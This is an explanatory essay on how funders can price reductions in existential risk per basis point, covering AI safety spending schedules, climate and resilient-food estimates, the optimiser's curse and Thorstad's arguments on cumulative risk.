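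Waiting to give is hardest to justify when the main danger is close. A donor who thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the opportunity to make AI safe will end should use an annual discount rate of at least 10%, even if they value every generation equally.

### When to spend on AI safety

Models designed for AI replace the steady discount rate with a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will arrive. Spending early helps if AGI comes soon, while investing first pays for more research if it comes late. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, an early model of this kind, recommends that donors save everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, spend about 3% of their capital a year around the median expected date, and slow down afterwards if AGI still hasn't arrived. *How do AI timelines affect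 the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another version of the same post, adds that the best spending rate stays below 5% a year even if AGI is expected very soon, but cautions that any of its many assumptions could easily be wrong.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool that calculates the best spending schedule for all AI risk funders together. They tentatively recommended spending at least 5% of capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule was 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest.

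Under the logarithmic formula above, a funder should spend 35% a year only if it discounts the future at 35% a year. Cook and Corlouer's higher rates therefore suit funders who think the important decisions will come very soon. Ransohoff assumes that new AI donors will spend 10% a year, which is within Cook and Corlouer's range.

A critic of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2% annual discount rate, which represents existential risks other than AI, was far too high. That rate implies an 87% chance of such a catastrophe within a century, compared with Ord's estimate of about 1 in 6 for all existential risks combined. A lower rate would make waiting to spend more attractive.

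The critic was also surprised that the heaviest spending always began after the most likely date for AGI, and asked whether this counted against the model. The pattern is less odd than it sounds, because forecasts often allow for a long delay, which can put most of the probability after the most likely date. The funders' money may also be growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling. But if AGI comes earlier than forecast, it could arrive before the heaviest spending begins.

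Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated how much funders lose by planning around the wrong AI timelines. With Cook's best guesses for the other inputs, a funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines and then learns that they are short can improve its expected result by 40% by changing its spending. The opposite discovery allows a 20% improvement. Because a funder loses more by wrongly expecting medium timelines than by wrongly expecting short ones, one that gives both forecasts equal weight has some reason to spend faster than halfway between the two plans.

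*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem inside an AI company, which divides its scarce computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces later risk, so in the model safety gets a larger share early on if the computing power is taken from customers. If going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, this allocation lowers the chance to 51%, a reduction of 2,400 basis points. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

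The same reason for acting early applies to the research philanthropists fund, even though they can't redirect a company's computing power. A safety technique that exists before a dangerous system arrives can protect people for as long as the system is used, but if it comes a year late, it can't reduce that year's risk. Gan's model and the earlier ones estimate how fast to spend, not the price per basis point. To find that price, a funder still has to work out how much the last project in each year's budget will reduce risk.

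## Testing projects against the bar

To test a project, a funder estimates how many basis points of existential risk it removes per dollar and compares the estimate with the funding bar. The comparison is easy, but the estimate is usually the product of several guesses, so a single weak guess can decide the result.

### A climate fund, step by step

Grilo published an unusually clear example. He tested the Climate Change Fund run by Founders Pledge, an organisation that helps entrepreneurs give to charity.

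Grilo first needed an estimate of the existential risk from climate change. Ord guessed 0.1% over the next hundred years, 80,000 Hours gave an upper bound of about 0.01%, and the researcher John Halstead's best guess was 0.001%. Grilo took the geometric mean of the three numbers (the cube root of their product), which is 0.01%, or one basis point.

Under current policies, he expected people to emit about 3.76 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2020 and 2100. Spreading one basis point over those emissions gave 0.273 basis points for each trillion tonnes avoided. Johannes Ackva, who leads the climate team at Founders Pledge, guessed that the fund could avoid a tonne for somewhere between $0.0001 and $10. Grilo fitted a distribution to this range and got a mean of 2,340 tonnes per dollar. At that rate, a billion dollars avoids 2.34 trillion tonnes:

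2.34 trillion tonnes × 0.273 basis points per trillion tonnes = 0.64 basis points

Grilo's bar was 2.17 basis points per billion dollars, the median of the six estimates he had collected. The fund fell short of it by a factor of about three. It would have needed to avoid 7,940 tonnes per dollar to pass.

### How a few lucky cases set the mean

Most of Grilo's ten million simulations came out far below the mean of 0.64 basis points per billion dollars. The median was about 0.006, a hundredth of the mean, which implies $160 billion per basis point instead of $1.6 billion.

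The gap comes from Ackva's range, which spans a factor of 100,000. Grilo used a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very high values, and the best 1% of cases account for nearly three-quarters of its mean. In those cases, the fund avoids more than 29,000 tonnes per dollar. If it sustained that rate, it would eliminate all emissions until 2100 for less than $130 million. Even at the mean rate, a billion dollars would prevent about 60% of those emissions.

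Grilo thought the mean was too high. It was about 70 times an optimistic estimate that Founders Pledge had made for the Clean Air Task Force, a charity the fund supports, and about 7,000 times an estimate for planting forests. Ackva thought the earlier Founders Pledge analysis had greatly understated the uncertainty in both directions. A wide range is reasonable for a fund that pays for advocacy, because a campaign may achieve nothing or change the law in a large country. But narrowing the range to $0.001 to $1 would lower the mean to about 150 tonnes per dollar and raise the price to about $25 billion per basis point, even though the median would stay the same.

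The result also depends on how Grilo combined the three risk estimates. If he had given each a one-third chance of being right, the expected risk would have been their ordinary average, 0.037%. The fund would then have removed about 2.4 basis points per billion dollars, just enough to pass. It would have passed easily on Ord's estimate alone, at about $160 million per basis point, and failed on Halstead's alone, at about $16 billion.

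Founders Pledge did not dispute the conclusion. Ackva agreed that climate projects were not the best way to reduce existential risk at the margin, and said he usually steered flexible donors elsewhere. Matt Lerner, the organisation's research director, said that many of its 1,700 members were not open to every cause, so the fund often moved money that would not otherwise have gone to effective charities. The bar matters for a donor who might fund biosecurity instead, but not for one who will only give to climate projects, because that donor's money could never have bought a basis point elsewhere.

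### AI safety research as a benchmark

A funder can also compare a project with existing work that could use more money. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere suggests technical AI safety research as the comparison, for example by talented PhD students in a programme such as MATS. If the project is less cost-effective than this research, the funder can fund the research instead.

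Sempere prices this research by estimating what the whole AI safety field has cost and achieved so far.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Existential risk removed | 0.01% to 2% (1 to 200 basis points) |
| People in the field | 300 to 10,000 |
| Annual cost per person | $70,000 to $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years |

The geometric means of the last three ranges are about 1,700 people, $102,000 and 4.6 years, which multiply to about $800 million. Sempere's simulation gives a median price of $26.7 million per basis point, so in the simulation the field typically removes about 30 basis points of existential risk.

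Sempere finds the effect of a whole field easier to imagine than the effect of one researcher. For one researcher, he would have to multiply the chance that their research agenda is sound by the chance that their work makes the difference, and the result would be too small to judge by intuition. SoGive had doubts about all four inputs. It suspected that the field might have removed more risk, used fewer people, and involved much shorter careers, all of which would lower the price, but that each person might cost more.

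Dividing a field's achievements by its number of researchers gives the effect of the average researcher, and the next one probably adds less. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an EA Forum post, thought 500 people would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of effort reduces risk by the same amount. Under that assumption, if a field grew from one person to 1,700, the next researcher would remove about a seventh as much risk as the average one. That would raise Sempere's median to about $200 million per basis point.

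MATS might do better than this because it selects promising people and gives them experienced mentors. Sempere expects it to be at least as cost-effective as the field's average. The benchmark would have to change if a new billionaire funded all the plausible research.

### Why it is safer to average basis points per dollar

Sempere's mean was about $94 billion per basis point, 3,500 times his median. A simpler example shows how a mean can get so high. Suppose a $1 billion project is equally likely to remove 100 basis points or a hundredth of one. It costs either $10 million or $100 billion per basis point, which averages about $50 billion. But a funder who paid for many such projects would remove an average of about 50 basis points per project, at about $20 million per basis point.

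In basis points per dollar, the bad outcome counts as almost zero. For a fixed cost C and an uncertain risk reduction R, the general rule is:

mean of (C / R) ≥ C / (mean of R)

Sempere's mean of $94 billion may not converge with more simulations. He recommends a beta distribution for probabilities, and one fitted to his range for the risk removed would put so much probability near zero that the true mean price would be infinite. The simulated mean would then depend mostly on how close to zero the smallest simulated values fell. The standard deviation, about $70 trillion, is consistent with this.

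Grilo averaged basis points per dollar. If he had averaged dollars per basis point instead, his estimate for the climate fund would have been roughly $20 trillion per basis point. His choice gives the expected risk reduction, but it also gives great weight to the most favorable cases, so a funder should check whether those cases are possible.

Averaging basis points per dollar can also mislead when the cost is uncertain and the funder has to finish the project. Suppose a project removes 10 basis points and is equally likely to cost $100 million or $1.9 billion. The average of the two rates is about 53 basis points per billion dollars, or about $19 million per basis point. But the funder pays $1 billion on average for the 10 basis points, or $100 million per basis point. The right calculation here is the expected risk reduction divided by the expected cost.

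### When a project might raise the risk

Sempere counts only the good that the AI safety field has done, but acknowledges that its overall effect could be negative. By warning that AI will be powerful, the field may have encouraged less scrupulous people to build it. He points out that the rationality community, which overlaps with AI safety, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted imitators.

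A funder could respond by choosing work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. Sempere notes that this work could still attract attention to AI. A funder could also accept some chance of harm, or decide that AI is now so well known that more safety research won't attract much more attention. The last argument is stronger today than when Sempere wrote the review, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that safety techniques also help companies build more capable systems.

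Even a modest chance of serious harm can raise the price per basis point considerably. Suppose the field has an 80% chance of having removed 30 basis points and a 20% chance of having added 60. The expected reduction is 12 basis points instead of 30, so the price is 2.5 times as high. If the chance of harm were one in three, the expected reduction would be zero.

Dollars per basis point is a particularly bad unit for projects that increase risk. A $1 billion project that adds 10 basis points of risk has a price of minus $100 million per basis point, so sorting projects from lowest price to highest would put it ahead of every project that reduces risk. Measured in basis points of reduction per billion dollars, it scores minus 10 and ranks below all of them.

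Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, included the chances of failure and harm in a 2023 report on existential risk projects. She described twelve hypothetical outcomes of spending $100 million. The table shows four of them, with the risk reductions scaled up to $1 billion of spending.

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Reduction if good (bp/G$) | Expected reduction (bp/G$) | Price per basis point |
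|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 0.3 | $3.3 billion |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | $310 million |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | $145 million |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | $1.8 million |

Scenarios 6 and 9 both pass Grilo's bar, and 9 is cheaper, but a project like 9 has an 80% chance of doing nothing and a 9% chance of raising the risk. Duffy found that a funder even slightly averse to wasting money or doing harm could prefer to do nothing. A bar stated in expected basis points therefore suits a funder who will accept many failures, and some damage, for a better average result.

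Duffy judged three of her scenarios, including 11, implausible because they removed much more risk than even optimistic researchers usually projected. The other nine ranged from 0.2 to 7.2 basis points per billion dollars, or about $5 billion to $140 million per basis point. Sempere's mean for AI safety research, 136 basis points per billion dollars, is well above that range. Adjusting for diminishing returns would lower it to about 18.

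### Careers measured in microdooms

Nikola Jurkovic, another EA Forum writer, estimated in 2023 how much one more career in AI safety would reduce existential risk. He used three deliberately simple models and assumed in all of them that the risk from AI was above 20%.

In the first, returns are logarithmic, and growing the field to 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points of risk. With 350 people already in the field, the next career removes 49 microdooms, or about half a basis point. In the second, growth from 350 to 10,000 people steadily removes 10 percentage points, so each career removes about 10 microdooms.

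The third model assumes that the existing 350 people together remove 10 percentage points of risk, and that a tenth of them are responsible for 90% of that reduction. The average person removes 286 microdooms, but the median person removes only 31. The average is higher than the 90th percentile, 269, because a few people account for most of the reduction.

Jurkovic did not give a cost per career. The table uses $3 million, based on an assumed 30 years at $100,000 a year.

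| Estimate | Microdooms removed | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, unequal effects | 286 | $1 million |
| Next person, logarithmic returns | 49 | $6 million |
| Median person, unequal effects | 31 | $10 million |
| Next person, steady returns | 10 | $30 million |
| Jurkovic's minimum | 1 | $300 million |

These very low prices depend almost entirely on the assumption that the field can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. Under the logarithmic model, the risk reduction from each additional career also falls quickly as the field grows. With 3,500 people instead of 350, the next career removes 5 microdooms, and the price rises to $60 million per basis point. Jurkovic concluded that every model pointed to at least one microdoom per career. That estimate leaves room for large errors in his assumptions and still meets Grilo's bar of about $460 million per basis point,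 though it doesn't account for the possibility that the next career does harm.

### Checking the Rethink Priorities figure

Sempere also quotes a much-discussed example from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that released a tool in 2023 for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users can change the inputs, but the tool comes with default projects, including a very large one to prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

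The defaults give this project a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it. The increase would be 30% as large as the reduction from a success. A critic who thought these defaults too pessimistic calculated that the project would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century, for $8 billion to $20 billion.

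Sempere's price of $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point is correct only if the project removed 50 percentage points of risk. If the 0.6% is in percentage points, or 60 basis points, the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

The corrected price may still be too low. Another commenter noticed that the critic's calculation left out the chance of making things worse, which the tool includes. Including it would reduce the 60 basis points to about 52 and raise the price to between $153 million and $383 million per basis point. The tool also measures a project's effect as a proportion of the existing risk. If the 0.6% is a relative reduction in a 10% risk, the project removes only 6 basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each. At that price it fails Grilo's bar, which it would pass if the 0.6% were in percentage points.

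A funder can't learn much from either version about what AI safety work costs. Rethink Priorities advised users to put very little trust in the defaults, because its staff had struggled to agree on them. The critic thought $8 billion could achieve more. The team replied that any amount of money might be too little if the technical problem was very hard, and that the money might be unnecessary if it was easy. Even if the difficulty was somewhere in between, someone would have to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution.

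Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, divides donations between other funds, including some that work on catastrophic risks. For each of these funds, researchers estimate how much good the next dollar does and how quickly that falls as more money arrives, using data from its managers where they can get it. They also score each fund under eight attitudes to risk. Estimating the effect of the next dollar avoids treating an average cost as a marginal one, and the risk scores let cautious donors see whether a project's value depends on a few very good outcomes.

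### Resilient foods

Some of the lowest published cost estimates are for resilient foods, such as mushrooms, that people could produce without much sunlight after a nuclear war or another disaster that ruined harvests. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, a 2022 paper by Denkenberger and colleagues, compares these foods with AI safety research. Denkenberger runs an organisation that works on resilient foods.

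The paper models a chain of events in which a disaster cuts food production, hunger causes civilisation to collapse or develop worse values, and this reduces what humanity can achieve in the long run. Research and planning before the disaster would make each of the later steps less likely. One version of the model uses a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses estimates by Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors. For the next dollar spent, both versions give about 99% confidence that resilient foods are more cost-effective than AI safety. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the figures are 86% and 95%.

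The authors later put the median benefit at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's future potential per dollar, and converted this to 500 basis points per billion dollars. The correct conversion is 2,000, because 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times a billion is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The price per basis point is therefore $500,000 if the per-dollar figure is right, or $2 million if the 500 is right. The estimate applies to a programme of about $100 million, so a funder could not expect to spend a billion dollars at that price.

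The top of the range is hard to believe. Grilo lists 95th percentiles of 20,000 basis points per billion dollars for the survey version and 80,000 for Sandberg's. At those rates, spending $100 million would save 20% and 80% of humanity's future potential, respectively. The higher figure could be right only if most of that potential were at risk from disasters that ruin harvests, and a modest research programme could save nearly all of it.

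The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, asked outside experts to evaluate the paper. One evaluator strongly objected to its estimate that about $86 million could prevent roughly 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. The evaluator thought the estimate left out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying raw materials, and assumed that food distribution would survive the war. The authors replied that they had counted only spending before the disaster, but agreed that the figure was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

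Their conclusion could hold even if the true cost were 100 times as high, since the 500 basis points per billion dollars would fall to 5, still above Grilo's bar. But the evaluator also questioned whether the estimates were independent, since a quarter of the survey's respondents were Sandberg's co-authors. The authors said that Sandberg had not seen the survey results before giving his estimates, though they accepted that people in such a small field could influence one another.

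The evaluator also objected to the comparison with AI safety, because a weak case for AI safety would make resilient foods look good even if they achieved little. The authors had meant to show that resilient foods deserved money as well as AI safety, not instead of it. A price per basis point avoids this problem by letting a funder judge each project on its own.

### Zhang's proposal for a .01% Fund

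Few projects publish an estimate of how much existential risk they remove. Zhang's *.01% Fund* (March 2022) proposed a new grantmaker, or a programme within an existing one, that would ask for one. It would fund projects that could each reduce existential risk by more than 0.01 percentage points if all went well. Each project would have to cost between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point, including the value of people's time.

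The fund would make much smaller grants, of $30,000 to $10 million, to help such projects start. Applicants would need a model that made sense on its own terms and had no obvious flaws, and their projects could not carry a large risk of doing harm. Successful projects could then use better evidence to apply to bigger funders. Zhang hoped that a clear target would encourage people to look for ambitious projects, and that the fund's staff would become skilled at judging numerical claims.

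Zhang expected the fund to work mainly outside AI, where people had a clearer idea of what would help. Early calculations could use published risk estimates, including Ord's and those in Aird's database. Later, the fund might hire forecasters and produce its own estimates.

Small early grants make sense because the target describes what a project achieves if it succeeds. Suppose a $100 million project would remove one basis point of risk but has only a 10% chance of working. A funder who pays for everything in advance spends $1 billion per expected basis point. If a $3 million study can reveal whether the project will work, the funder can pay for the study first and fund the project only if the result is positive. This costs $13 million on average for an expected tenth of a basis point, or $130 million per expected basis point.

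One reader asked for estimates of how much existing projects reduced risk, and suspected that nobody could measure an effect as small as a basis point. Zhang had no such estimates. Most work so far had built up the effective altruism movement or set priorities, and in AI it was often unclear whether a project raised or lowered the risk. He thought large engineering projects aimed at a specific danger would be easier to model. His examples were vaccine platforms, refuges, and sequencing the genetic material in a sample to detect new pathogens. He agreed that rough calculations for these might have to come before the fund.

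Without examples, applicants could not tell what a convincing estimate looked like, and the fund could not check whether $1 billion per basis point was a demanding standard or one that almost any project would meet.

### The optimiser's curse

Zhang also worried that asking for big numbers would attract bad models, and that the fund might support projects whose estimates added up to saving the world ten times over. The optimiser's curse would cause this. Suppose 100 projects are equally good, but each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of 10. The project with the highest estimate will usually look about 300 times better than it is.

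The rarer good projects are, the more a funder should discount a high estimate. Suppose 5 in every 100 proposals remove 10 basis points per billion dollars, the rest remove 0.1, and an evaluator sorts each one correctly 90% of the time. About 14 projects will look good, but only 4 or 5 of them will be good. The 14 remove an average of 3.3 basis points per billion dollars, which is a third of what the evaluator expects but enough to pass Grilo's bar. If only 1 proposal in 100 is good, the average falls to 0.9, and funding everything that looks good no longer meets the bar.

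In a 2011 essay for GiveWell, Karnofsky argued for a similar correction. He thought people who relied on explicit calculations full of guesses rarely allowed enough for how hard it is to do good. A commenter raised this argument against Jurkovic's estimates, noting that such calculations are difficult even in global health, where charities can check their results. The commenter was much more sceptical of very high estimates for AI safety.

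Zhang thought the problem was real but overstated. He expected the fund to get better at judging models, and he thought early mistakes would waste little money because later funders could examine a project again before spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He also suspected that people who argue in words make the same mistakes, which are harder to notice because nobody has written down a number. Later funders can catch early mistakes only if they make their own assessments. If they treat an early grant as evidence that a project is good, the original error will spread.

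Another concern was that organisations would estimate their own effectiveness. One commenter gave the example of ALLFED, Denkenberger's organisation, which had made its own estimates for resilient foods. The commenter said some funders liked ALLFED less as a result because they thought the numbers were too high. The commenter suspected that people passionate about their work find this kind of bias hard to avoid, and wanted a funder to develop its own ability to estimate risk reductions. The commenter also suggested spending more on analysis for larger grants, since a $100 million grant easily justifies a $50,000 study but a $30,000 grant does not.

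By 21 September 2022, about six months after publishing the proposal, Zhang had no real plans to create the fund. He invited anyone with a suitable background who was excited about the idea to contact him.

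## Why equal basis points can differ in value

Zhang's proposed fund would have judged projects by how many basis points they removed from total existential risk. A commenter on *.01% Fund* objected that this number depends partly on risks the project does not affect. Suppose a project eliminates a 1% risk that is independent of all others. If there are no other risks, total risk falls from 1% to zero, a reduction of 100 basis points. If the other risks total 99%, total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, a reduction of 1 basis point.

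A reader thought the total should have started at 100%, since 1% and 99% add up to that. The commenter explained with a 1% chance of a biological catastrophe in 2030 and a 99% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2040 if humanity gets that far. People have to survive both:

probability of survival = (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0099, or 0.99%

Without the biological risk, the probability would be 1%. The project gains so little because the AI catastrophe would probably kill the people it saved ten years later. For any independent risk, the rule is:

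basis points gained = 10,000 × risk removed × probability of surviving everything else

The reader's sum would be right if the two catastrophes could never both threaten the same world. For example, AI might advance suddenly or gradually, but not both, so the dangers of a gradual advance don't reduce the value of a project that makes a sudden one safer.

### Survival probability as a unit

The commenter proposed measuring the proportional change in the probability of survival instead.

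| Other risks | Survival before | Survival after | Absolute gain | Gain as a share of survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 100 bp | 1% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 1% | 1 bp | 1% |

Zhang had no firm opinion on which measure was better. He had chosen absolute basis points partly because they were simple and partly because they made it easier to compare with funders such as Open Philanthropy.

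Absolute points are better for calculating expected value. If survival is worth V and a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is V times the probability of survival. Each basis point therefore adds V/10,000, whatever the other risks are. The project in the table is worth 100 times as much in a world with no other dangers, which the proportional measure does not show.

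The proportional measure is more useful when people disagree about other risks. Suppose a $9 billion project would eliminate an independent 1% risk from pandemics. A funder who puts all other risks at 10% expects to gain 90 basis points, at $100 million each. A funder who puts them at 50% expects to gain 50 basis points, at $180 million each. If both will pay up to $100 million per basis point, only the first accepts the project, even though they agree about what it does. Measured proportionally, both would agree that it raises the chance of survival by about 1%.

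Whether the pessimist should decline depends on what else the money could buy. If the alternatives are other pandemic projects, each will cost the pessimist 1.8 times as much per basis point as it costs the optimist, so the bar should rise to $180 million. But if the 50% risk comes from AI, the pessimist has a good reason to fund AI safety instead. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point would remove about 99 basis points of total risk, because pandemics are the only other danger.

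The proportional measure doesn't settle disagreements about the risk that a project targets. Cutting AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 2% on the pessimist's estimate, from 50% to 51%, but by only 1.1% on the optimist's. The choice of measure also doesn't affect how a single funder ranks projects, since the funder divides every absolute gain by the same probability of survival.

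### How much do other risks matter in practice?

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an extreme example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, and so a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it to only 3.2%. The first improvement removes 500 basis points of the risk it targets and 200 of total risk, while the second removes 4,000 basis points of the risk it targets but only 160 of total risk. A grantmaker who looked only at the reduction in each separate risk would choose the second, even though it reduces total risk by less.

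In an experiment, participants divided an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three independent risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. In a forum post about the study, Elga (2025) suggests showing decision makers whole spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk.

Grilo replied that real risks are much smaller than those in the study, which included an example where humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving. If no risk is above about 10%, he argued, adding up the separate reductions gives a close enough estimate. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small cut in the larger risk raises the overall chance of survival by 10% more than an equal cut in the smaller one. If the chances are 80% and 99%, the difference is about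 24%.

If total existential risk is 1 in 6, as Ord estimates, removing one basis point of a small independent risk lowers the total by about 0.83 basis points, which raises the price per basis point of total reduction by a fifth. This difference is small compared with the 40-fold spread in the 2021 forum answers. But if someone estimates the other risks at 90%, removing the same basis point lowers the total by only 0.1 basis points, which makes the price ten times as high.

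### This century's risk and all future risk

Zhang's question covered the next hundred years, but the value of surviving them depends on what happens afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in one period, such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, then:

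cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

Thorstad applies this to a well-known calculation by Bostrom. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, was worth at least 100 million lives.

Thorstad points out that the calculation works only for cumulative risk. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk per century can be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Ord's estimate for this century is about 90,000 times that limit. Later generations would also have to keep the risk this low. After a single century with a 10% risk, it would take about 100,000 centuries with no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

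This argument assumes that the danger is the same in every century. One of Thorstad's readers imagined that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Raising the 1% to 1.01%, a gain of one basis point, then raises the chance of lasting a billion years by exactly 10⁻⁸. The general rule is:

reduction in cumulative risk = reduction in near-term risk × probability of surviving everything later

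Thorstad replied that a constant rate is a reasonable approximation if risk varies little between centuries, and that anyone who expects the risk to fall sharply should give reasons.

His other paper, *High risk, low reward*, calculates the value of reducing risk this century. If every century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r, surviving this century is worth v/r, because humanity can then expect 1/r centuries including this one. Reducing this century's risk by one basis point is worth a ten-thousandth of that, which is 18 days of the world's existence if the risk is 20% per century and five years if it is 0.2%. Halving a 20% risk removes ten times as many basis points as halving a 2% risk, but each is worth a tenth as much, so the two reductions are equally valuable.

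Thorstad then considers a "time of perils", in which the risk stays at 20% per century for a while and then falls permanently. The table converts his results into the value of removing one basis point this century, measured in years of the world's existence.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 0.8 years | 8 years | 80 years |
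| 10 centuries | 0.2 years | 1.4 years | 13 years |
| 50 centuries | 0.05 years | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |

A basis point is worth 1,600 times as much in the most hopeful case (the top right corner of the table) as in the bottom row. Someone who gives the most hopeful case a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the danger to last, should value a basis point at about 8 years.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an EA Forum post, uses similar reasoning. It supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost completely safe, and a 10% chance that people saved from one catastrophe would survive until then. Together, these make risk reduction 100 times less valuable, but its value is still enormous if the future could contain 10⁵² people. A commenter replied that the argument then depends on much stronger assumptions, including that a technology could remove nearly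 all other dangers and that people would use it well.

*High risk, low reward* finds little support for the hope that humanity will soon become wise enough to be safe or that richer societies will spend enough on safety. But it leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, which is the forum post's main reason for optimism.

This dispute, like the value placed on a life, affects the choice between reducing existential risk and improving global health, but not the choice between projects that reduce extinction risk in the same century.

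### SoGive's price for a century's basis point

SoGive used Thorstad's argument to convert its value for a basis point of cumulative risk into a price for a basis point of risk per century. Its modest scenario, with 10¹⁴ beings over 800,000 years, made a cumulative basis point worth £50 trillion. For humanity to have a 0.01% chance of lasting all 8,000 centuries, the risk per century must fall to about 11 basis points. Ord's estimate is 1,667, so this is a fall of 1,656. SoGive divided one number by the other:

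£50 trillion / 1,656 = £30 billion per basis point

This even division is a mistake. The risk has to fall by 1,656 basis points in each of the 8,000 centuries, whereas SoGive wanted the price of one basis point in this century. The 1,656 basis points also contribute very unequally. If the risk in every century fell one basis point at a time, the last step would provide more than half of the 0.01% chance of survival, and the first would provide almost nothing. The method also leaves out everyone who would live if humanity survived for thousands of years but not for the full 800,000.

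The answer is still close to the right one for SoGive's assumptions. Spread evenly, 10¹⁴ beings come to 12.5 billion per century. With a constant risk of 1 in 6, the v/r formula gives:

0.0001 × 12.5 billion × 6 = 7.5 million lives

At SoGive's £5,000 per life, these are worth £37.5 billion. The match is a coincidence, because the two methods agree only when the future can last about a million years. In SoGive's largest scenario, a future of up to 100 billion years, its method gives £1.5 × 10⁵² per basis point, 100,000 times the formula's result.

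SoGive called its calculation a lower bound because existential risk might be concentrated in the near term. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving all later centuries, a basis point of risk reduction this century would be worth £25 trillion even in the modest scenario.

### Extinction and other catastrophes

Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, partly for simplicity. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, Zhang settled on a 50% threshold, under which a catastrophe is existential if it leaves the future with less than half of its potential value. This includes futures just under the threshold, extinction, which leaves 0%, and the worst possible future of suffering, which he put at −100%.

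A one-basis-point reduction is worth more for some of these risks than for others. The mildest catastrophe destroys 51% of the future's potential, extinction destroys all of it, and the worst future is twice as bad as extinction. If preventing a basis point of extinction risk justifies spending $100 million, the same reasoning justifies $51 million for the mildest catastrophe and $200 million for the worst future. According to *Total existential risk*, an EA Forum reference entry, people who compare existential risks by probability assume that they are equally severe, which is usually reasonable. The assumption is least reasonable near the 50% threshold.

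One participant in the forum thread wished that existential risk could be a purely empirical matter, independent of anyone's moral beliefs. Zhang's definition doesn't allow this, because two people might agree exactly on what life would be like under a permanent, comfortable dictatorship but disagree about whether half of life's potential had been lost, if one of them valued freedom more. Another participant replied that any definition that includes such dictatorships has this problem, and was open to discussing only extinction. But that would exclude a future in which people survive while AI permanently controls everything else, which the second participant considered about as bad as extinction.

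Funders can handle this dispute by pricing extinction risk first, as in the imaginary asteroid example, and then scaling that price for other outcomes. If a funder thinks a permanent dictatorship would be 60% as bad as extinction, it should pay 60% as much for each basis point by which it reduces the risk of one. The 60% is still a value judgement, but anyone who disagrees can replace it with their own number.

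Stein-Perlman wanted a basis point to represent a ten-thousandth of the difference between a catastrophic future and a nearly ideal one. This unit could also measure projects that make the future better without preventing a catastrophe. Another participant pointed out that humanity could survive until 2121 without having a wonderful future. If survivors achieved, on average, half of what was possible, reducing extinction risk by one basis point would be worth half of Stein-Perlman's unit.

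### How long the reduction lasts

Projects that reduce existential risk by the same number of basis points this century may have very different effects later. In the Rethink Priorities report *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán calls the length of time a project keeps reducing risk its persistence. A law limiting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repealed it, while a shield in space might protect the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years.

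In one of the report's examples, extinction risk is 0.2229% a year, or 20% over a century. Halving the annual risk for five years lowers the century's risk by about 45 basis points, and halving it for the whole century lowers it by about 945. A project that halved the annual risk for a thousand years would also be credited with about 945 basis points if the funder counted only the first hundred years.

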